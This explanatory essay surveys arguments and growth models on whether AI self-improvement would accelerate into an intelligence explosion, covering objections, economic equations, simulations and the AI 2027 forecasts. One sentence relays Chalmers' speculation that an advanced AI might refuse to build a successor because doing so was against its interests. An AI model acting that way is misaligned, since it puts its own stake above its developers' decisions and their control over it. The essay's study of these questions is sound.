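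Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A better fisher doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining fish are still harder to catch. Even if each unit of research achieves only slightly less than the one before, the decline could become severe over many rounds of self-improvement.

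But growth can accelerate even if each improvement is harder than the last. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability takes 50% more research than the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that machines do per year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, which is hyperbolic growth. If each doubling instead takes two and a half times as much research as the last, it takes 25% longer, and growth slows. So Thorstad needs to show that difficulty rises faster than research capacity, not just that it rises. He acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

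Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the economic version of this rejoinder in a 2023 review of the arguments about AI and explosive growth. In standard models of innovation, ideas get harder to find, but a larger economy can support more researchers. If AI can do most human work, the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, who then increase output and find more ideas. These models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns. Thorstad sets such economic claims aside as contentious but worth serious consideration. This is reasonable, because a huge number of AI workers could transform the economy without any of them being a thousand times as intelligent as a person. But humans might still lose their lead to a large enough population of excellent machines, even if none were that intelligent.

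Thorstad's third objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Building power plants and chip factories may be among the parts that are hard to speed up. Yudkowsky accepts the principle in his reply to Chollet. He guesses that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because experiments would still need computing power. He also expects intelligent agents to look for ways around an obstacle, as people have done throughout economic history. Such agents might, for instance, replace large experiments with many small ones, though how far such substitutes can go would have to be measured.

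The fourth objection is that matter and energy run out. Transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and packing in more of them makes chips overheat. Everyone in the debate accepts that there are limits, but Chalmers replies that human intelligence, as a product of evolution, is unlikely to be close to the highest that physics allows.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on leading chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs.

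Whether growth is linear depends on the scale here too. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponentially growing odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, although hours of human work aren't units of intelligence either. But whatever intelligence turns out to be, a feedback loop only requires each round to add enough research ability to produce the next.

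### Can one mind run ahead of its culture?

François Chollet argues against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a scientific field with a fixed stock of discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty. Researchers arrived one after another. Each had the same amount of effort available and used it to make the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could. The first researcher's contributions were worth 801 points on average, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that the impact of successive researchers falls exponentially, so an AI that improved itself would eventually stagnate, and could sustain linear progress only with exponentially growing resources.

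Chollet's figures don't fit an exponential decline very well. The second researcher achieved 39% as much as the first, but the third achieved 79% as much as the second. At a constant rate of decline, the third would have scored about 120. More importantly, anyone working through a finite stock of discoveries must eventually slow down, so we can't use the simulation to predict whether AI research will slow at slightly above human level or vastly above it. Chollet allows that progress could look exponential at first if many big discoveries remained. He also presents the model as a blog-post suggestion that nobody has tested against data.

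Chollet makes a deeper objection in his 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length. He holds that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and develops only through a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire normal human abilities, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have done modern science. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. No individual could build a human-level AI alone, because that takes a civilization's books, tools and millions of minds. He therefore expects an AI to contribute to this collective process, as people do, rather than outpace it.

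Yudkowsky replies that a mind can be general enough without being able to solve every conceivable problem. Human brains evolved on the savanna but coped on the Moon, because the same physical regularities hold in both places. He also rejects the inference from exceptional people. All humans have nearly the same brain design, so the differences between them can't show what a very different design could do. Someone making the same inference from the cleverest chimpanzee could have wrongly concluded that no primate would ever build a rocket.

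He argues that one mind can outpace a civilization, and cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Within three days it had surpassed what people had learned over many centuries. He also points to a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. Adding people to a team can be an inefficient way to add intelligence, because they have to communicate in human language, which is slow.

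AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can overtake the accumulated knowledge of a culture. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could quickly play millions of games. A system learning about drugs, or about training large AI models, has to wait for results from trials or training runs. And Kasparov had learned from the same chess literature as his opponents. So Chollet still has a reasonable point about how much experience a mind needs and how long it takes to get.

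His point about culture is weaker against today's AI than against an isolated machine. Chalmers had already argued, in reply to critics who stressed bodies and culture, that designers could give an AI both. Language models now learn much of human culture from text, and a trained model, unlike an educated adult, can be copied. A machine may therefore depend on civilization for its knowledge without being limited to civilization's pace.

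### Which objections would stop the compounding?

Some of these objections, if correct, imply that gains would not build on one another. Others imply only that the process would be slower, limited or spread across many systems.

| If this is true | What happens to self-improvement |
|---|---|
| Humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence | It barely starts |
| More intelligent machines are no better at designing machines | It does not compound |
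| Improvements get harder faster than machines' research capacity grows | It compounds at first, then fades |
| Some research steps can't go faster | It speeds up, but only to a fixed multiple of the old pace |
| Physics and the stock of discoveries are finite | It compounds until the limits come near |
| Machines need experiments, tools and one another | It compounds across companies and economies, not inside one machine |
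| Better AI research does not carry over to other fields | It produces extraordinary AI researchers, not general superintelligence |

Almost nobody defends the first row, and the second is hard to defend now that AI models write much of the software behind AI research. People still disagree about the third. The examples of Turing, ancestral apes and AlphaGo Zero can't settle it, because it depends on how quickly AI research is getting harder compared with how much research capacity each advance adds. The points in the next three rows make an intelligence explosion within days much less likely than Bostrom thought, but machines could still become far more intelligent than people over years or decades.

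Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to build the next machine. People might prevent it, or an advanced AI might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they generally agreed that the government would not block such research, for fear that a foreign power would build such machines first.

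## When does a feedback loop accelerate, and when does it fade?

Machines could keep getting better at AI research and still improve more and more slowly, if the research gets harder faster than they get better at it. To find the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, let $A$ be some measure of how good AI is, and suppose that the speed at which $A$ rises depends only on its current level:

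$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $p$ sets how much improvement speeds up as the AI gets better. If $p$ is 1, doubling $A$ doubles the speed of improvement. The next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes the same time as the last, and growth is exponential. If $p$ is 0.5, doubling $A$ makes improvement only 41% faster, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In general, each doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before.

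| Exponent $p$ | Speed of improvement when $A$ doubles | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 2 times as long | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.4 times as long | Quadratic |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | The same | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as fast | 0.71 times as long | Hyperbolic |
| 2 | 4 times as fast | Half as long | Hyperbolic |

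Any exponent above 1 makes the equation reach infinity at a finite date, but that date can be far away, as Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Suppose AI's intelligence would double in a year if it kept improving at its initial speed. With an exponent of 2, the equation reaches infinity after one year. With 1.1 it takes ten years, and with 1.01 a hundred.

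Some economists rule out exponents above 1 because they would imply infinite knowledge, which is impossible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objects that this argument assumes a very abstract model holds forever. Exponential growth also stops eventually, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but it still describes the early part of many processes well. A hyperbolic equation could likewise describe AI progress well through a millionfold improvement, then fail before the singularity.

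Growth can also keep speeding up without leading to a singularity, for example when $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A \log A$. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil preferred this form because he saw no good theoretical reason for an exponent above 1. He reasoned that a network of $n$ people is worth about $\log n$ to each of them, and so $n \log n$ in total. In equations like these, only a narrow band of cases lies between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord finds that the band becomes much wider once the equations include the generation time, which is how long one pass around the loop takes.

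### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research that helps explain why the exponent might be high or low:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers, $\delta$ is how productive each one is, and $A$ is the level of technology they have reached. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies the equation to AI by letting $A$ stand for algorithmic efficiency.

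The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if $\lambda$ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if $\lambda$ is 0.5, because some researchers try the same things or spend their time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrated with his fishing pond. If $\beta$ is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep doubling efficiency at regular intervals. If $\beta$ is 1, they add the same amount of efficiency every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers could make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and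 the amount of data it learns from.

If the number of researchers is fixed and $\beta$ is above 0, growth fades. Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

For much of history, better technology may itself have increased the number of researchers. In a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes, better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas, so population and technology both grow hyperbolically. The link from better technology to more people weakened around 1970, but AI could restore the feedback loop, because the same computers can run more copies of a more efficient program.

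### Replacing the researchers with AI

Suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power $C$. If $A$ measures how much research work each unit of computing power can do, the total amount of AI labour is $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the simple growth equation again, with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. When $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the exponent exceeds 1 and growth accelerates.

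Each time $A$ doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which multiplies the speed of research by $2^{\lambda}$. But the next doubling is $2^{\beta}$ times as hard, so each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | $\lambda - \beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda - \beta = 0$ | $\lambda - \beta = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
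| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten together | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |
| All doublings together | 41 months | No limit | No limit |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. They take a little over three years in the first case and about 75 years in the last. But the first two doublings take about 20, 24 and 29 months in the three cases, and those differences would be hard to detect in noisy data.

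A feedback loop that fades can still be fast at first. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a case where the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, even though AI improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

More computing power speeds up the loop but doesn't change whether it accelerates. Doubling $C$ once multiplies the speed of progress by $2^{\lambda}$, but $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues point out in reply to Good that automating all the research isn't enough to make the loop accelerate either.

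The condition becomes easier to meet if $C$ grows because AI improves, for example when a company spends its revenue from better models on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with feedback between different fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

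The substitution $L = CA$ concerns the computing power needed to run AI researchers, while most measurements of algorithmic efficiency concern training. The two may improve at similar rates. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which efficiency doubled every 15 months for running systems and every 16 months for training them. This analysis supports treating the rates as similar, but it covers only one kind of program, from before today's language models.

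The derivation also assumes that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a loop could accelerate for a while and then stall if AI can improve only some of the processes that training needs. Ord concludes that high returns over a limited range are evidence for continued acceleration but can't establish it, because returns may be lower beyond that range.

### Two meanings of *r*

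Papers often state the condition as "$r$ is greater than 1", but they define $r$ differently. Eth and Davidson use $r$ for the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In Jones's equation this is $\lambda/\beta$, provided research effort grows at a steady rate. Ord uses $r$ for the whole exponent, $1 + \lambda - \beta$. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, so the threshold is the same, but the values usually differ. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

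The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the ratio is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. Starting from a 12-month doubling, the singularity then comes after about 75 months instead of 41. Duplicated effort makes both acceleration and fading more gradual, so the dates can't be worked out from the ratio alone. Below, $r$ means the ratio.

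### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Two computer scientists had put machines in place of researchers long before economists applied Jones's equation to AI. The first was Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, at the point when machines reach human ability in the relevant fields:

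$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac$$

In the first equation, spending money at a rate $R$ adds machine researchers, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose $a$ so that the human community alone would double $x$ every four years. At a spending rate of 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

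He calculated that the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years if $R$ is 1, 11.1 years if it is 0.1, and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long. He guessed that hardware with a human brain's computing power cost $10 million in 1985, and that forty years of falling prices would cut the cost of ten thousand such machines to $100 million. If the software were ready and $10 million a year were spent from then on, the community would become infinite about 11 years later, around 2036.

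Solomonoff treated the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, but thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He assumed that a constant number of researchers could keep doubling computing power per dollar every four years, which in Jones's terms sets $\beta$ to 0. Any positive $\lambda$ then leads to a singularity. His result depends on this assumption, which the chip industry's growing need for researchers contradicts. Solomonoff saw that the improvement had depended on a series of radically new technologies. For those nobody had yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

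In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine with $n$ times the processing capacity would do much more than $n$ times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to put their ideas into words. This implies a $\lambda$ above 1, which Jones's equation doesn't allow. Copies of an AI may well coordinate better than people do, but they could also duplicate more work, since they start with the same knowledge and habits.

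*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models the world's knowledge, $W$, and the speed of computers, $V$. It first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so $V = e^{W}$. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed reaches a singularity, becoming infinite in a finite time.

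Moravec then decided that this assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how weak they could be and still produce a singularity. $V = W^2$ still produced one, and growth became merely exponential only with $V = W$. If we treat $W$ as accumulated research, $r$ is 2 under $V = W^2$, because doubling the research doubles speed twice, and exactly 1 under $V = W$.

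Kurzweil's model combines $V = W$ with steadily rising spending on computers. Sandberg asks why that spending should grow independently of knowledge when knowledge makes the economy richer. If growing knowledge raised spending at all, Kurzweil's equations would produce a singularity too, though he thought a mathematical singularity unlikely.

The computer scientist Hal Finney disagreed with Moravec in a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would waste effort, the two effects that $\beta$ and $\lambda$ represent. Another participant complained that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

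### More AI workers, or better ones?

When $A$ doubles in the standard model, the same computers can run twice as many AI workers, but the workers don't become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence whenever that would help more.

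Eth and Davidson convert gains in ability into the same unit. If a more capable model speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies of the old model would, they count the improvement as one doubling. This works if some number of weaker workers can always match a stronger one. Tadepalli finds that implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

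Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. The number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Suppose that a 1% rise in $A$ increases efficiency by $\eta$% and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by $\mu$%. Growth keeps accelerating only if

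$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

When $\eta$ is 1, the first condition is the familiar $\lambda > \beta$. In the second, $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, with 0 meaning not at all. Neither kind of progress can replace the other, and the smaller ratio determines the long-run result.

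If AI's efficiency rises without limit but it can do only 90% of the tasks, the loop runs into the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described, and research goes at most ten times as fast when $\sigma$ is 0. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. An AI that supplies as much labour as 100 researchers and works alongside 100 people then can't bring the total above the work of 200.

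Tadepalli estimated the first ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5× a year and staff about 2.4×, which gives a ratio just above 1. The second estimate uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task up to its horizon and no longer ones. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributed slightly less than half of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to computing power. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs.

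| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with a value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit seems more reliable, because the efficiency ratio is the smaller of the two in 80% of the simulations.

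Even that finding depends on how fast efficiency grows, which researchers disagree about. Tadepalli pooled estimates ranging from 1.1× to 3.2× a year. Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year would raise the efficiency ratio to about 2.7, although that guess is for training models rather than running them.

The capability ratio may be too high because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions, while much of AI research is deciding what to try next. The horizon for work that people would use may also be growing more slowly than the one METR measures.

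Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and that need could make acceleration harder. The model also treats better-than-human judgment about which research to pursue only as an efficiency gain, which could make acceleration look harder than it is. Because the model assumes that some tasks always remain for people, it doesn't cover full automation, where the standard derivation begins.

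Even an accelerating loop might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to accelerate. AI could become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but improve slowly at other work for lack of suitable training data.

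## How fast could the growth become, and what would end it?

In the growth equations so far, improvement is continuous, so AI does research slightly faster as soon as it gets slightly better. In reality, developers have to design, train and test each new generation of AI before it can help with the next. Ord shows that this delay limits how explosive the growth can be, because no quantity can reach infinity at a finite date unless the time between generations falls towards zero.

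### Growth that outruns every exponential

When $A$ rises at a rate proportional to $A \log A$, the form Kurzweil preferred, the solution is

$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{kt}}$$

Here the exponent grows exponentially. If $A$ goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third, because the number of zeros doubles every year. $A$ eventually overtakes any curve with a fixed doubling time, but it is finite at every date.

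Such growth is rare in continuous equations, but it is the normal kind of faster-than-exponential growth when improvement comes in generations. The table compares two processes that both start with $A = 2$. With a fixed generation time, each generation takes six months and squares $A$. With a shrinking generation time, each generation adds only 1 to $A$. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

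| Generation | Fixed time: completed | Fixed time: $A$ | Shrinking time: completed | Shrinking time: $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | 4 | Month 12 | 3 |
| 2 | Month 12 | 16 | Month 18 | 4 |
| 3 | Month 18 | 256 | Month 21 | 5 |
| 4 | Month 24 | 65,536 | Month 22.5 | 6 |
| 5 | Month 30 | 4.3 billion | Month 23.25 | 7 |
| 20 | Year 10 | A number with about 316,000 digits | A minute before month 24 | 22 |

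$A$ stays finite under squaring, even though squaring looks far more explosive, because only a finite number of squarings have happened by any given month. The process that adds 1 fits infinitely many generations in before month 24, so $A$ passes every finite number by then. This requires absurdly short generations: the 20th lasts about a minute and the 30th less than a tenth of a second.

So a singularity occurs only if the generation times add up to a finite total and $A$ keeps growing without limit. If the generations shrink too slowly, for example to a half, a third and then a quarter of the first one's length, there is no singularity, however large the gain per generation.

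Nobody can train a large model in a tenth of a second, and developers also need time to test the finished system and run experiments, some of which must be large to show whether a method works. Ord points out that the loops in AI development vary greatly in length. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out quickly if the rest stayed the same.

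Suppose $A$ doubles every generation and the generation time halves from 12 months until it reaches a floor of one month. The first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Growth accelerates for about two years and then becomes exponential, with $A$ multiplying by 4,096 every year. Ord considers a path like this plausible, with growth starting as an exponential at the pace of human research, speeding up as machines shorten the loop, continuing as a faster exponential, and finally leveling off.

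A rising growth rate doesn't necessarily lead to a singularity. If some measure of AI, $A$, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a forecaster might fit a hyperbola and predict a date for the singularity. But if the monthly growth rate simply kept rising by ten points, $A$ would never become infinite. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

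### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Ord classifies the possible kinds of growth but doesn't estimate how fast AI would improve. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

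| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× | Researchers' estimates and a simple economic model |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Data on image recognition, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning |
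| Doublings of the pace when parallel labour doubles, $q$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumptions about duplicated effort and computing power |

The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. If the current doubling takes $D_i$, the next takes

$$D_{i+1} = 2^{\,q(1/r_i - 1)}\, D_i$$

After each doubling, $r$ falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that $r$ reaches zero at the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months before AI took over. With the median inputs, the first doubling therefore takes about 11 days, and the next takes about 3% less time. Progress accelerates until $r$ drops below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the limit, and then slows down.

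They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. A year of progress here means the progress made in one year at the recent pace, from software and computing power combined. For comparison, about three years passed between OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and o3.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
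|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. Both figures depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. Because software had supplied about half of recent progress, fitting three years of progress into one takes six years' worth of software gains. If software kept improving at its initial speed, this would require a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance under the chosen range. Fitting ten years into one would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. These probabilities nearly match the simulated results, so over a full year the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The feedback matters more over shorter periods. At a constant speed, only 21% of runs would fit three years of progress into four months, compared with 41% in the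 simulation.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five researchers estimated between 2× and 20× for overall progress, and most methods that produced a single figure for software gave between 10× and 28×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8×, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time the simulation starts. Their estimate of $r$ began at 1.4, rose to 4 after two adjustments and fell to 1.2 after three more. They warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and have little confidence in the specific numbers, especially the distance to the limits.

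Some of their assumptions, such as fixed computing power, probably make progress look too slow. Others may make it look too fast, such as the assumptions that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, and that more research labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. In a version where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also uses a higher $r$ and a more distant limit.

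They also tested what happens if each new system has to be trained from scratch, so that developers use some of their software gains to shorten training. The results changed by no more than two percentage points. This is compatible with Ord's argument, because in a typical accelerating run software has to double about five times before the pace doubles. Training therefore has to get somewhat faster, but not close to instantaneous.

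AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) criticizes Davidson and Houlden's simulation for converting every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers. AI Futures Project thinks it more natural to model how good AI is at choosing and interpreting experiments, which it calls research taste. It also considers the adjustments to $r$ ad hoc. Its own model avoids most of these adjustments by simulating the years before full automation, but relies on guesses about research taste.

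### How assumptions become dates

Davidson and Houlden don't say when AI will take over the research. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they accepted a lower chance of being right so that they could give specific details.

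AI 2027 first extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length it assumed a "superhuman coder" would need. For each later milestone, it estimated how long people would take to reach it without AI's help, then divided by the expected speedup from AI. If people would need four years and AI made research ten times as fast, the step would take about five months. With median inputs, this method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially.

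AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later realized that its method had left out diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, however hard the remaining improvements became. A bug also made the model overestimate how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

The AI Futures Model replaced this method in December 2025. It has three stages:

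1. AI automates coding. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that will take, then projects when a company will have it, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The company can then automate all its AI research.
3. AI improves itself, either accelerating to superintelligence or stalling until the company gets more computing power.

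With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and updated inputs each added about a year. If only research taste improved in the third stage, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster.

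The forecast dates for full coding automation are very sensitive to the assumed trend in time horizons. With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delayed the date by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the shorter doubling time seen since 2024 gave a date of 2030.

During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
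|---|---|---|
| April 2025, old model | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| December 2025, new model | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo's own median | Full coding automation | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo's own median | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026, all the forecasters | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | 2027 |

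The last milestone is harder than full coding automation, so the shift in November was even larger than the dates suggest.

Early in 2026, the scenario's least accurate prediction was about the feedback loop. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the scenario's authors' own estimate, AI was contributing only 17% as much to research as predicted. By August, AI Futures Project judged that overall progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It considered the early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate because China hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario had described.

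Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the scenario. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. They now estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

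Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulation runs that matched the new estimate, and in these the median date for replacing human AI researchers was February 2027. But these runs were at the extreme of the model's range, so either some of its inputs were badly wrong or the estimate of the speed-up is too high. Either way, the February 2027 date deserves little confidence. They reached no firm conclusion about why the model's predictions had not matched the estimate. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

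Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused so much of the speed-up. He also objects that the estimate, even if correct, covers only AI research. The model treats general superintelligence as a further milestone on the same path, while many people who expect slower progress think AI will need data from other fields that takes time to collect. METR's finding is not evidence against that view. The same objection applies to the 2025 scenario, so accurate predictions about coding and revenue can't confirm its later chapters.

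### What would bring the growth to an end?

If computing power is fixed, even an accelerating loop must end when software can't get any more efficient. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and suppose that training an AI able to do all AI research takes about 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would then cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 10,000, though the uncertainty in that figure runs from 100 to a million.

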